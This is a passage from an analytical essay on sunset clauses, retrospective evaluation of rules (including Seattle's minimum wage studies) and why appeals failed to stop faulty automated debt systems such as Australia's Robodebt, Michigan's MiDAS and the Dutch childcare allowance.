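When repealing a lasting rule requires the consent of all three parties, a majority of two cannot repeal it if the third refuses. If the rule has an expiry date, all three must consent to keep it, so any one of them can end it by refusing to renew it.

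An expiry date also gives an opponent bargaining power. Suppose both chambers want to keep the invented benefit at 300 a month. The president would accept 200, but prefers no benefit to one of 300. Without an expiry date, the chambers can ignore him and the benefit stays at 300. If the benefit is about to expire, he can veto a renewal at 300, and the chambers must settle for 200 or lose the benefit.

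A rule with a sunset clause can lapse by accident even where no one has a veto. Suppose a legislature has three members and needs two votes to pass anything. If one member wants to keep the rule, one wants to end it and the third abstains, neither renewal nor repeal can pass. The rule then ends if it has a sunset clause, and otherwise stays in force.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators would accept the permanent policy that applies again after expiry, not on the temporary policy itself. In the paper's example, the president's threat works because he would accept having no benefit.

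### Agency reviews in Texas and Colorado

Texas has used sunset dates since 1977 to review its state agencies, which the legislature usually continues for another 12 years at a time. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps. First, the agency writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then examine the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations. The commission's ten legislators and two members of the public hold a hearing, then meet again to vote on the commission's recommendations. Finally, the legislature debates a bill on the agency as it would any other bill. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

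The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes, and merged another 54 or transferred their work. At least five in six reviews therefore left the agency in existence. In 2025 the legislature continued the prison system and the Department of Information Resources, among others, according to the Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025).

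Abolishing an agency does not always end its functions. In 2025 the Texas legislature did not pass either of two bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, so the commission ceased to exist that September. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029. Texas has also nearly lost agencies that it wanted to keep. In 2009 the legislature adjourned without continuing several agencies, including the transport department, and the governor had to call a special session.

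Most of the effect comes through amendments. About 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. In 2018–19, for example, a review found that the state's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, and the legislature cut licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Texas had been holding sunset reviews for four decades by then, so the process had been slow to fix these laws. The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and revenue gains since 1985, but at least part of this is forecast rather than measured. The $135 million it claims for 2025 is based mainly on a staff estimate of how much placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster would save over five years.

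Legislators tend to add provisions to a bill that has to pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that special interests have used the sunset process to enlarge state government.

In 1976, Colorado became one of the first three states to pass a sunset law. An office within its Department of Regulatory Agencies carries out the reviews, whereas in Texas legislators sit on the reviewing body. Eventually 36 states passed broad sunset laws, but by 1992 only 22 still used them. Gersen explains that the reviews took agencies and committees a great deal of time and seemed to bring few benefits. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the reviews had ended only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

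A review of an agency may not examine the formulas the agency uses. The Texas criteria come closer than most to requiring this, because reviewers must ask whether an agency uses artificial intelligence, how it oversees that use and how that use affects its work. But a payment formula with a fault like the one in the 1972 pension law could do a lot of damage in the 12 years between reviews.

### Expiry dates for regulations

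In Australia, ministers and agencies make detailed rules, called delegated legislation, under powers granted by parliament. Under a 2003 law, most of these rules lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them. The Attorney-General can postpone the expiry date. A minister can remake a rule without first winning a vote in parliament, so a useful rule is less likely to lapse because of deadlock. The drawback is that the department that wrote a rule usually also decides whether to keep it, although either chamber of parliament can reject the new version.

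The US Congress debated a general sunset law in the 1970s but never passed one. In January 2021 the federal health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless officials reviewed them on schedule. The next administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, before any regulation had expired under it.

Such a scheme risks letting regulations lapse because staff run out of time to review them. If a department has 1,000 regulations to review within five years and can manage 150 a year, 250 will expire without review, whatever their merits. The department can avoid this by reviewing faster, but each review will then be less thorough.

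In April 2025, President Trump ordered several energy and environmental agencies to write expiry dates into their regulations. Each agency has to amend its own rules before any can expire under the order, and it cannot let a regulation expire if a statute requires it.

### Tax cuts with an expiry date

The expiry dates in the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2017 came from budget procedure. The Senate can pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, but any senator may object to a provision that would increase the deficit after the years the bill covers. Setting the objection aside takes 60 of the 100 votes. A tax cut that expires by the end of those years avoids the objection.

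An expiry date also allows a larger annual tax cut, as *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) illustrates. Suppose Congress may give up $10 billion of revenue over ten years. A lasting tax cut can then cost $1 billion a year, but one that expires after five years can cost $2 billion a year. When the cut is about to expire, Congress can extend it for five more years under a new ten-year limit. The number of federal tax provisions due to expire rose from 18 in 1990 to 69 in 2010.

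Congress extended the 2001 tax cuts for two years in December 2010. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent but let rates rise on the highest incomes, as President Obama wanted. The expiry date had given him bargaining power, because the House could have blocked any increase if the rates had been permanent. Most of the 2017 cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Congress made the bulk of them permanent in July of that year.

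Neither tax law made renewal depend on a review. Members had official cost estimates and argued about the cuts at length, but nobody had to show before the vote what the cuts had achieved.

Even cost estimates can fail to show what renewal costs. Estimators measure a bill against a baseline, a forecast of what will happen without it. Kysar points out that if the baseline has temporary tax cuts continuing, renewing them appears to cost nothing. In 2025 the Senate used such a baseline for the 2017 tax cuts. Forecasts of doctors' fees had the opposite effect, because they included the scheduled fee cuts and so made repeal look expensive.

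### Gersen's defence and Kysar's criticism

Gersen defends temporary laws mainly because legislators know more when they vote on renewal than when they first pass the law. For example, if the 1972 pension formula had expired after three years, Congress would have had to vote in mid-1975, six months after the Hsiao panel identified the fault. Experts still disagreed about the replacement, so Congress might have renewed the formula for a year or two. But it could not have left the fault in place without a vote, which is what it did until December 1977.

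Kysar replies that legislators can also use new information to amend a permanent law. In 1993 Congress wrote into law a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV, and in 2008 it removed the ban because scientists agreed that such travel posed little risk to health. The example shows that repeal is possible, as she argues, but this repeal took 15 years.

New information helps only if legislators act on it. Kysar argues that pressure from interest groups often prevents this. Gersen concedes that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it extensively changed the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste when renewing it in 1986. It has renewed other programmes by changing only the date. Gersen had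 no comprehensive study to draw on, so these examples show only that renewal is not always automatic.

A second vote is worth more when the first decision was more uncertain. Gersen accepts that if a policy is probably right, another vote adds little information and gives opponents a chance to end it. Kysar objects that legislators would have to know in advance which of their laws rest on poor information.

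Expiry dates can also distort the evidence about a law's effects. If a government suspends its tax on investment profits for two years, investors will rush to sell before the suspension ends. Gersen warns that legislators may then overestimate how people would respond to a permanent change. When a law requires costly adjustments, people may instead wait for it to expire, which makes its effects look too small. A temporary law can also affect behaviour after it expires. In 2004 Congress gave companies a one-time tax reduction on profits they brought home from abroad. Official estimators expected it to raise $2.8 billion in its first year but to lose revenue in every later year of the ten-year forecast, partly because companies would keep profits abroad while waiting for another reduction.

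On lobbying, the two disagree about whether repeated votes increase what interest groups pay. Gersen assumes that a group pays no more than a law is worth to it:

value of a permanent law = v / (1 − δ)

Here v is the yearly benefit and δ is the value today of 1 received next year. If a tax break is worth $100 million a year to an industry and δ is 0.95, a permanent version is worth $2 billion and a five-year version about $452 million. Paying $452 million every five years has the same present value as paying $2 billion once, so on these assumptions expiry spreads the payments out without increasing their total present value. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest if they will need the same legislators again. Kysar argues that the constant threat of expiry lets members of Congress extract more. She could well be right in practice, since few industries would pay 20 years' benefits in advance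 for a law that a later Congress might repeal, while an expiry date lets legislators offer a renewal every few years.

Expiry dates add to a legislature's workload in the year of renewal. Gersen reports that in 1992 about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs found their agendas significantly constrained by expiring laws. He argues that the total workload need not be higher, because opponents of a temporary law have little reason to campaign for its repeal before it expires. Kysar answers that if the policy was right, passing it again is wasted effort.

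Gersen's and Kysar's positions overlap. Gersen favours temporary laws most when legislators are responding to a new and poorly understood risk. Kysar wants a general presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. She objects most strongly to laws made temporary only to satisfy budget limits. A new benefit formula with unpredictable effects is closer to an experiment, so both have reason to accept an expiry date for it. The case for an expiry date is weaker for a formula that has worked well for 20 years, especially if people have planned their retirement around it.

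### When renewal becomes a formality

Renewal is likely to become a formality when expiry would hurt many people at once. Households that count on 300 a month would see the end of the benefit as a cut, just as Kysar expects taxpayers to see the end of a tax cut as a tax increase. Few legislators would want to be responsible for that. Bundling adds to the pressure, because Congress often renews dozens of small tax breaks in a single bill and a member who doubts one has to oppose them all.

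Legislators are likely to repeat their previous decision if they have no new evidence. Texas publishes a staff report before the vote for this reason, but such a report is useful only if someone has measured the rule's effects in time. Even then, the report may change little if the budget treats renewal as free, if the people who wrote the rule also decide whether to renew it, or if a committee has too many expiring rules to study each one.

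A fallback can make it easier for legislators to refuse re-authorisation. The Texas legislature was able to let the Lottery Commission expire because another department could run the lottery. Similarly, a benefits law could let each household keep receiving its last monthly payment for up to a year after the formula expires. Legislators could then reject a faulty formula without immediately cutting anyone's income. The frozen payments would fit households less and less well as their earnings changed, which would give the legislature a reason to agree on a new formula before the year ran out.

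## Evaluating after adoption who gained and who lost

Seattle arranged early to collect the kind of evidence legislators need when they vote on renewing a rule. In June 2014 the city passed an ordinance that raised its minimum wage in steps to $15 an hour and then linked it to inflation. It also hired researchers to follow the effects. They had unusually detailed data, but their estimates changed considerably between versions, and another team reached a different conclusion.

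### How the researchers built a comparison

Seattle's minimum wage had been $9.47, as in the rest of Washington State. It rose to as much as $11 in April 2015 and $13 in January 2016, with lower rates for some employers, such as small firms whose workers received tips. According to Seattle Weekly's *Inside the Minimum Wage Data War*, the city asked for five years of research but budgeted $100,000 for 2015 and nothing afterward. Only a team from the University of Washington applied to do the work.

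A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because Seattle was booming. The researchers therefore constructed a "synthetic Seattle" from other parts of the state. They used 40 areas of about 100,000 people each and gave every area a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted average tracked Seattle's low-wage jobs as closely as possible from 2005 to mid-2014:

effect = Seattle's outcome − (w₁ × area 1 + w₂ × area 2 + … )

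The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If the weighted average would have kept tracking Seattle without the ordinance, a gap that opens later measures the ordinance's effect. The team excluded the county around Seattle, where employers might have raised wages in response. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the team repeated the calculation for 2,994 other groups of five neighbouring areas, none of which had changed its minimum wage.

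The estimated loss of hours depended heavily on what Seattle was compared with. Between spring 2014 and spring 2016, hours worked in jobs paying under $19 fell by 2.7 percent in Seattle and 0.3 percent in the rest of the state, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Jardim, Long and colleagues (2022) put the loss at 6.6 percent when they compared Seattle with synthetic Seattle.

### The 2017 results and the Berkeley study

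The team's first paper on the $13 wage, *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim, Long and colleagues, June 2017), estimated that the second increase raised hourly pay in low-wage jobs by about 3 percent but reduced hours by about 9 percent. A worker who experienced both changes would earn about 6 percent less. The paper estimated the average loss in 2016 at $125 a month. Hourly pay rose much less than the minimum wage, which went up 37 percent, because most jobs under $19 already paid more than $13.

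A week earlier, Michael Reich and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had published a study of Seattle's restaurants. They found that pay had risen and that the effect on the number of jobs was "not statistically distinguishable from zero", as Seattle Weekly's *Emails Show Mayor’s Office and Berkeley Economist Coordinated Release* reports.

The two results conflict less than the headlines suggested. When the Washington team looked at restaurant jobs at all wage levels, it also found no effect on employment. But in the 2022 version, when it counted only restaurant jobs paying under $19, it found that hours fell by 10 to 11 percent. Counting every job can hide losses among the lowest paid, because higher-paid cooks and managers dilute the effect. With a $19 cut-off, however, a waiter whose pay rises from $18.50 to $19.50 looks like a lost job.

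That second problem could be serious in a booming city. All of Seattle's net job growth over the two years was in jobs paying more than $19, and hours in jobs above $40 jumped in the same quarter the minimum wage reached $13. The researchers estimated that workers whose pay rose above $19 explained about a seventh of the measured loss of hours. They could not make the same correction for newcomers who started above $19 but would otherwise have started below it, so they accepted that their estimate probably overstates the loss.

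Many companies with several branches reported all their staff under one account, so the team also could not tell which of those employees worked in Seattle. It excluded these firms and others it could not locate, which together employed almost 40 percent of the state's workforce. In a survey, firms with several sites were somewhat more likely than others to report cutting staff, so the exclusion does not obviously exaggerate the harm.

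The estimated losses shrank as Jardim, Long and colleagues revised their work. A later abstract of their *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment* gives a 6–7 percent reduction in hours. Washington Research Council's *Minimum wage trade-offs* reports that the estimated loss of earnings per job fell from $125 to $74 a month. By 2022 the team no longer found a statistically significant effect on total pay in low-wage jobs.

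### Following the same workers

The 2022 article also follows individuals, which avoids the problem with the cut-off. The researchers took 14,409 people who earned less than $11 an hour in Seattle in early 2015. They matched each one to a person elsewhere in the state with similar pay, hours and work history, then followed both wherever they worked in Washington.

By the third quarter of 2016, the Seattle workers who still had jobs earned $15.08 an hour on average, compared with $12.84 for their matches. After small corrections for imperfect matching, the gap was $2.31. Low-paid workers in Seattle may come to earn more than their matches even without a higher minimum wage, for instance because many are students who later find better jobs. To allow for this, the team repeated the comparison with workers from 2012, before the ordinance, and found a gap of $0.76. Subtracting that gap leaves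 about $1.55 an hour as the ordinance's effect.

The team then divided the workers by how many hours they had worked in the nine months before the first increase. The table shows average effects over the first three quarters of 2016:

| | More experienced half | Less experienced half |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per quarter before the increase | $3,716 | $1,091 |
| Change in hours | −3.7% | −10% |
| Change in earnings per quarter | +$296 | −$2 |

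The average worker gained about $12 a week, but almost all of the gain went to the more experienced half. About a sixth of their gain came from working outside the city, which made up for some of the hours they lost. The estimated change of −$2 for the less experienced half is uncertain. In the third quarter of 2016, the estimate for this group was a gain of $35 with a standard error of $69, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about $100 to a gain of about $170.

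Tracking existing workers misses people who never got a job. The team therefore counted new entrants, defined as people paid under $15 who had not worked in the state for at least five years. Their number ended up about 10 percent lower than in synthetic Seattle, though the gap was statistically significant in only two of the six quarters, and then only by a lenient standard. This fits the view that employers cut hours first and later were slower to replace people who left.

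Less experienced workers may include both a student from a wealthy family and a parent returning to work, so a worker in this group is not necessarily poor. In 2017 Jardim and colleagues pointed out that judging the policy requires knowing which workers support a household, which payroll records do not show.

Later work has not settled the question. Nadler, Allegretto and colleagues at Berkeley (2019), in *Are Local Minimum Wages Too High, and How Could We Even Know?*, studied six cities including Seattle and found higher earnings and no significant job losses in food services. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, found similar results for fast-food restaurants in places where the minimum wage rose to $15 over seven years. These findings weaken the case that higher minimum wages destroy many jobs, but the number of jobs can stay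 the same while workers get fewer hours or beginners have fewer openings.

### What Seattle did with the findings

The increases continued on schedule. They were already in the ordinance, so the council did not have to respond to either study.

In autumn 2016, months before the $125 estimate appeared, the council declined to give the Washington team more money. Seattle Weekly's *As Relationship Soured, City Council Stopped Funding UW Minimum Wage Research Team* reports that councilmember Kshama Sawant attributed the decision to the team's methodology rather than its results. The timing is consistent with her account, but the decision left the team dependent on other funders, mainly foundations.

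The Berkeley report originally stated that the mayor's office had requested it. In emails obtained by Seattle Weekly, the mayor's staff and Reich arranged to release it for the ordinance's third anniversary. Reich had seen a draft of the Washington paper, and an adviser to the mayor asked him to save his criticism of it for later. Nothing in the emails suggests that he manipulated the data, and Reich (2017) wrote to the city that it had neither contracted nor paid for the work. When the Washington paper appeared, the mayor's office cited Reich's concerns in a letter to the paper's lead researcher, according to Seattle Met's *Policy Wonk*.

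The evaluation also lost its comparison group in 2017, when the minimum wage in the rest of the state rose to $11 and the other areas no longer showed what would have happened without an increase. The team ended its analysis at September 2016 and never measured the effect of the $15 wage that the ordinance was designed to reach.

### Planning an evaluation before adoption

A government can avoid some of these disputes by deciding beforehand which groups and outcomes to measure. If researchers later test 20 groups that the rule did not affect, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5 percent level, assuming the tests are independent. Supporters and opponents can then each cite the group that suits their case. Deciding early also leaves time to collect data. Washington is one of four US states that record hours worked, and in most others the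 reduction in hours would not have shown up in payroll records.

Evaluators should group people by their situation before the rule took effect. Otherwise, the rule itself may move households that lose money into the poorest group and households that gain money out of it.

Evaluators can then break down an average by group. Suppose a ministry changes the invented benefit so that households without earnings, who are the poorest tenth of recipients, receive 285 a month instead of 300, while all other recipients gain 10. The average change is 0.1 × (−15) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.5, so the reform looks successful even though the poorest tenth loses 5 percent of its benefit.

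The ministry knows these amounts from its own formula. It does not know how total incomes change once people adjust their working hours, and for that it needs a survey. Suppose incomes change by the same 7.5 on average and −15 in the poorest tenth, but individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 60. With n households under the new rule and n in a comparison group, the margin of error is:

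margin = 1.96 × 60 × √(2/n)

| | Households in each group | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 1,000 | +7.5 | ±5.3 |
| Poorest tenth | 100 | −15 | ±16.6 |

The survey can detect the average gain, but it includes too few poor households to rule out that the poorest tenth lost nothing, even though their loss is twice as large as the average gain. To measure that loss as precisely as the average, the ministry needs 1,000 households from the poorest tenth in each group. It can survey ten times as many households overall or, more cheaply, interview extra poor households and give them less weight when calculating the average.

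### Duties to review old rules

Most rules never get a study like Seattle's, but several governments require retrospective reviews. Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act, passed in 1980, requires federal agencies to review within ten years any rule with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has received, how complex the rule is, whether it overlaps with others and how conditions have changed. The section does not require the agency to measure which households gained or lost.

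Agencies decide for themselves which rules have a "significant" impact, so they can limit how many they review. When the federal health department proposed its expiry scheme in 2020, it reported that 85 percent of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. This is only indirect evidence of neglect, because an agency may review a rule and rightly leave it unchanged. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that reviews under section 610 mostly led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to carry out led to action more often.

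President Obama relied more on agencies' own choices. His January 2011 order gave them 120 days to draft a plan for reviewing their significant rules. The same auditors found that by 2014, more than 90 percent of 246 completed reviews had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove text. That is a much better record, but agencies may have selected rules they already wanted to change.

The European Commission's policy is to evaluate a law before proposing to revise it. Its evaluators ask whether the law works, what it costs, whether it is still needed, whether it fits with other laws and whether action at EU level adds anything. In the United Kingdom, a 2015 act requires ministers who regulate business by secondary legislation to include a review clause or explain why they have not. The first report is normally due within five years. If a department misses the deadline, the regulation stays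 in force.

### Forecast costs and actual costs

Reviews can also show whether governments predict costs accurately. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly on the environment or workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

For US environmental and workplace rules, regulators predicted the cost per unit, such as the cost of equipping one factory, better than the total cost. They overestimated the unit cost about as often as they underestimated it. Many errors in the total came from misjudged quantities. If an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a filter at 50 each, it forecasts a cost of 50,000. If only 700 comply, the cost is 35,000, but the air is dirtier than promised. An overestimated cost therefore does not prove that a rule's ratio of benefits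 to costs was better than expected. Harrington extended the comparison to 61 rules in 2006 and found no clear bias in the estimates of that ratio.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception, because forecasts of their unit costs were consistently too high. Firms free to choose how to comply often found cheaper methods than regulators had foreseen. All these comparisons cover only rules that somebody chose to study. A forecast of the total cost can also be correct even when the forecast of who pays is wrong.

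### Weighting gains by income

Once evaluators know each group's gains and losses, they have to decide how to add them up. US guidance from 2003 counts every dollar equally and asks agencies to describe the distribution separately. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised it to let agencies give more weight to effects on people with low incomes:

weight = (median income / group's income)^1.4

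The exponent of 1.4 reflects an estimate of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose a rule gives 100 million to households with twice the median income and costs 50 million to households with half the median income. Without weights, the rule yields a net gain of 50 million. With weights, the gain counts as 38 million and the loss as 132 million, for a net loss of 94 million.

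Supporters argue that counting dollars equally is also a value judgement, one that favours people with more dollars. Critics reply that taxes and benefits can redistribute more cheaply than regulations, and that officials should not build a contested view of fairness into a technical calculation. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. In this example, the rule passes if the exponent is below 0.5 and fails if it is above. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 guidance.

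Publishing the unweighted effects for each group would let readers apply their own weights, and any weighted total has to be calculated from those figures. The 2003 guidance allows agencies to publish them, so even after the reversal, an agency can show that a rule harms the poorest tenth.

### Agencies that grade their own work

An agency that wrote a rule has reason to find that it works. The poor results of section 610 reviews support the suspicion that agencies favor their own rules, although a lack of money and staff could also explain them. But Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found that agencies' forecasts mostly overestimated the costs of rules, whereas an agency trying to make its rules look good would underestimate them.

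One remedy is to have a separate body check the evaluation. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, examines selected evaluations, and the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee has assessed the quality of departments' larger reviews. Although these bodies can criticise a weak report, they cannot supply data that nobody collected.

Hiring outsiders to do the whole evaluation is a stronger remedy, but Seattle did this and still controlled the budget. A government that wants credible results could set aside money for all the planned years at the start and let an independent body choose the researchers. It could also give rival teams access to the same confidential records. The federal data used in the Berkeley study included jobs and total pay but not hours, so Reich's team could not use them to check the most important finding, which was about hours.

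## Why individual appeals did not stop faulty benefit systems

Appeals can expose a fault in a rule even when nobody has planned an evaluation, because people who are wrongly billed have a reason to complain, and a tribunal that hears several of their cases may notice a common cause. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all had a working right of appeal when their benefit systems demanded money from thousands of people who owed little or nothing. Appeals did not stop these demands because the Australian government ignored rulings against it, most people in Michigan never appealed, and the highest Dutch administrative court approved the rule.

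### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt was a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The government ended it in June 2020. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had reported correctly. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

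Suppose a benefit pays students 500 a fortnight, reduced by 0.5 for every 1 they earn above 400. The Australian tax year starts in July. A woman works full-time from July to December for 2,000 a fortnight, then stops working to study. From January to June she claims the benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earns nothing.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
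| Earnings per fortnight, July–December | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January–June | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January–June | 500 | 200 |
| Benefit due for the 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 2,600 |

The system calculates that she received 3,900 too much. The department also charged a 10 percent "recovery fee", so it would demand 4,290 from a student who owes nothing.

This closely resembles the case of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a year before becoming a student. Uneven income like hers was common. A report for the later public inquiry, summarised on the policy website Austaxpolicy, found that fewer than 3 percent of people with earnings on youth payments, and about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income throughout the year.

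Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax and benefit records, but an officer reviewed the most suspicious cases and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt left that work to the recipient. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary of the inquiry's findings by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The pilot therefore showed that the system would often treat silence as proof of a debt. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but did not send it.

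### Rulings that the department ignored

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private, normally with only the recipient present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, which usually led to a published decision.

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the use of averaging to establish a debt, while about 114 others accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Almost four out of five of these decisions therefore questioned the method.

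In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, asked the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It sent a written submission that left two of the questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an average could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it continued to use averaging. In later cases it did not mention the ruling to the tribunal, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

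The department never appealed an adverse first-tier decision to the second tier. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against one such appeal warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. The department justified its position by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging, yet it avoided seeking a higher ruling that could have settled the disagreement.

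In December 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had also advised it that averaging was inconsistent with the law. An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft in August 2018, but officials never had the advice finalised.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in early 2017 but also failed to stop it, concluding that it complied with the law. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

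Robodebt ended after Amato took her case to the Federal Court in 2019 and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The government later cancelled or refunded the debts based on averaging. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a further settlement that requires the government to pay $475 million in compensation, on top of about $112 million distributed in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

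### Michigan's fraud findings and the appeals nobody made

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which could find people guilty of fraud without an official's decision. It compared claims up to six years old with employers' pay records. These records often gave only a quarterly total, which MiDAS spread evenly over 13 weeks. If a person earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the system could treat them as having earned $500 a week while claiming.

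MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. It issued a finding of fraud if they did not answer within ten days or if an answer matched its criteria for fraud. The penalty could reach four times the supposed overpayment, so a person said to have been overpaid $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. A state review of 22,427 of them found that about 93 percent did not involve fraud. A later, fuller count found an error rate of 85 percent among some 40,000 fully automated findings. When an employee had taken some part in the decision, 44 percent of the findings were still wrong, perhaps partly because reviewers deferred to the automated output.

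People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know that the agency had accused them. It often sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. The agency could treat their silence as evidence of fraud and then let the finding become final because they had not appealed. People who did receive a notice often could not tell from it what they had allegedly done wrong.

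The agency's victims had more success in the ordinary courts. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit for their claim ran from when the state took their money, not from the notice. In 2022 it held that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

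### The Dutch court that upheld strict repayment

Dutch parents could receive an allowance that covered most of their childcare costs if they paid the rest themselves. The tax office paid the allowance in advance and checked claims later. A risk-scoring program helped choose which claims officials examined, but a repayment rule determined how much parents owed. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

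Suppose childcare costs 10,000 and the allowance covers 8,000. The parents must pay the other 2,000 but have proof of paying only 1,500 of it. Under the strict rule, they must return all 8,000. If the tax office instead reduces the allowance in proportion to the costs they can prove, they keep 95 percent of it and return 400.

Many parents appealed and lost. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held for years that the law required the tax office to reclaim the full amount. Lower courts generally followed it. On 23 October 2019 the division changed its interpretation and ruled that the tax office could reduce the allowance proportionately. Parliament had not amended the relevant law, so the court could have adopted the milder reading earlier.

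A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the courts as well as the tax office and politicians, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the judicial division apologised and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

In this case, appeals made the rule harder to correct. Each appeal that parents lost gave the tax office another precedent and gave parents' lawyers a reason to advise against appealing. An official who judged the rule by the share of appeals the tax office won would have concluded that it was sound.

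### How few errors appeals correct

If a ruling applies only to the person who appealed, then:

share of errors corrected = share of people who appeal × share of appeals they win

Suppose a faulty formula assigns a debt of 2,000 to each of 100,000 people who owe nothing, and those who appeal win 80 percent of the time:

| | 2% appeal | 20% appeal | One ruling binds every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose debt disappears | 1,600 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
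| Amount cancelled | 3.2 million | 32 million | 200 million |
| Wrong debt that remains | 196.8 million | 168 million | 0 |

Even a tenfold rise in appeals leaves 84 percent of the errors in place. An agency might also accept defeat quietly because, on the table's figures, it loses only 2,000 by giving up one case but would lose 200 million if it challenged the decision and a higher court rejected the method for everyone.

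The actual numbers for Robodebt were more extreme. Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives figures for the scheme's three phases that total 1,149,190 reviews, so the 431 adverse decisions equal about one for every 2,700 reviews. Not every review produced a debt, but the department said about 80 percent of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 eventually did.

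Agencies can also present a small number of successful appeals as evidence of accuracy. When SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reported how many people won their appeals, a department spokeswoman replied that the tribunal had set aside less than 0.1 percent of reviews completed with a debt. That percentage would also be low if many debts were wrong but hardly anyone appealed.

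A random check can distinguish between the two. If an agency investigates 400 debts chosen at random and finds that 90 percent are wrong, the error rate for all debts is probably within 3 percentage points of that figure. The check doesn't depend on who has the time, records or confidence to appeal, so it would have worked in Michigan as well.

### Publication and Australia's new tribunal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important first-instance decisions on benefits. It also recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that experts could find faults without waiting for an appeal.

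The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It must publish any decision that its president thinks involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. It can also order an agency to attend a hearing. The president may send an important case to a senior panel, and members who are not judges must take its ruling into account in similar cases. The president must also tell ministers about systemic issues that the tribunal identifies. Parliament revived the Administrative Review Council, which the government had stopped funding in 2015, to investigate such issues.

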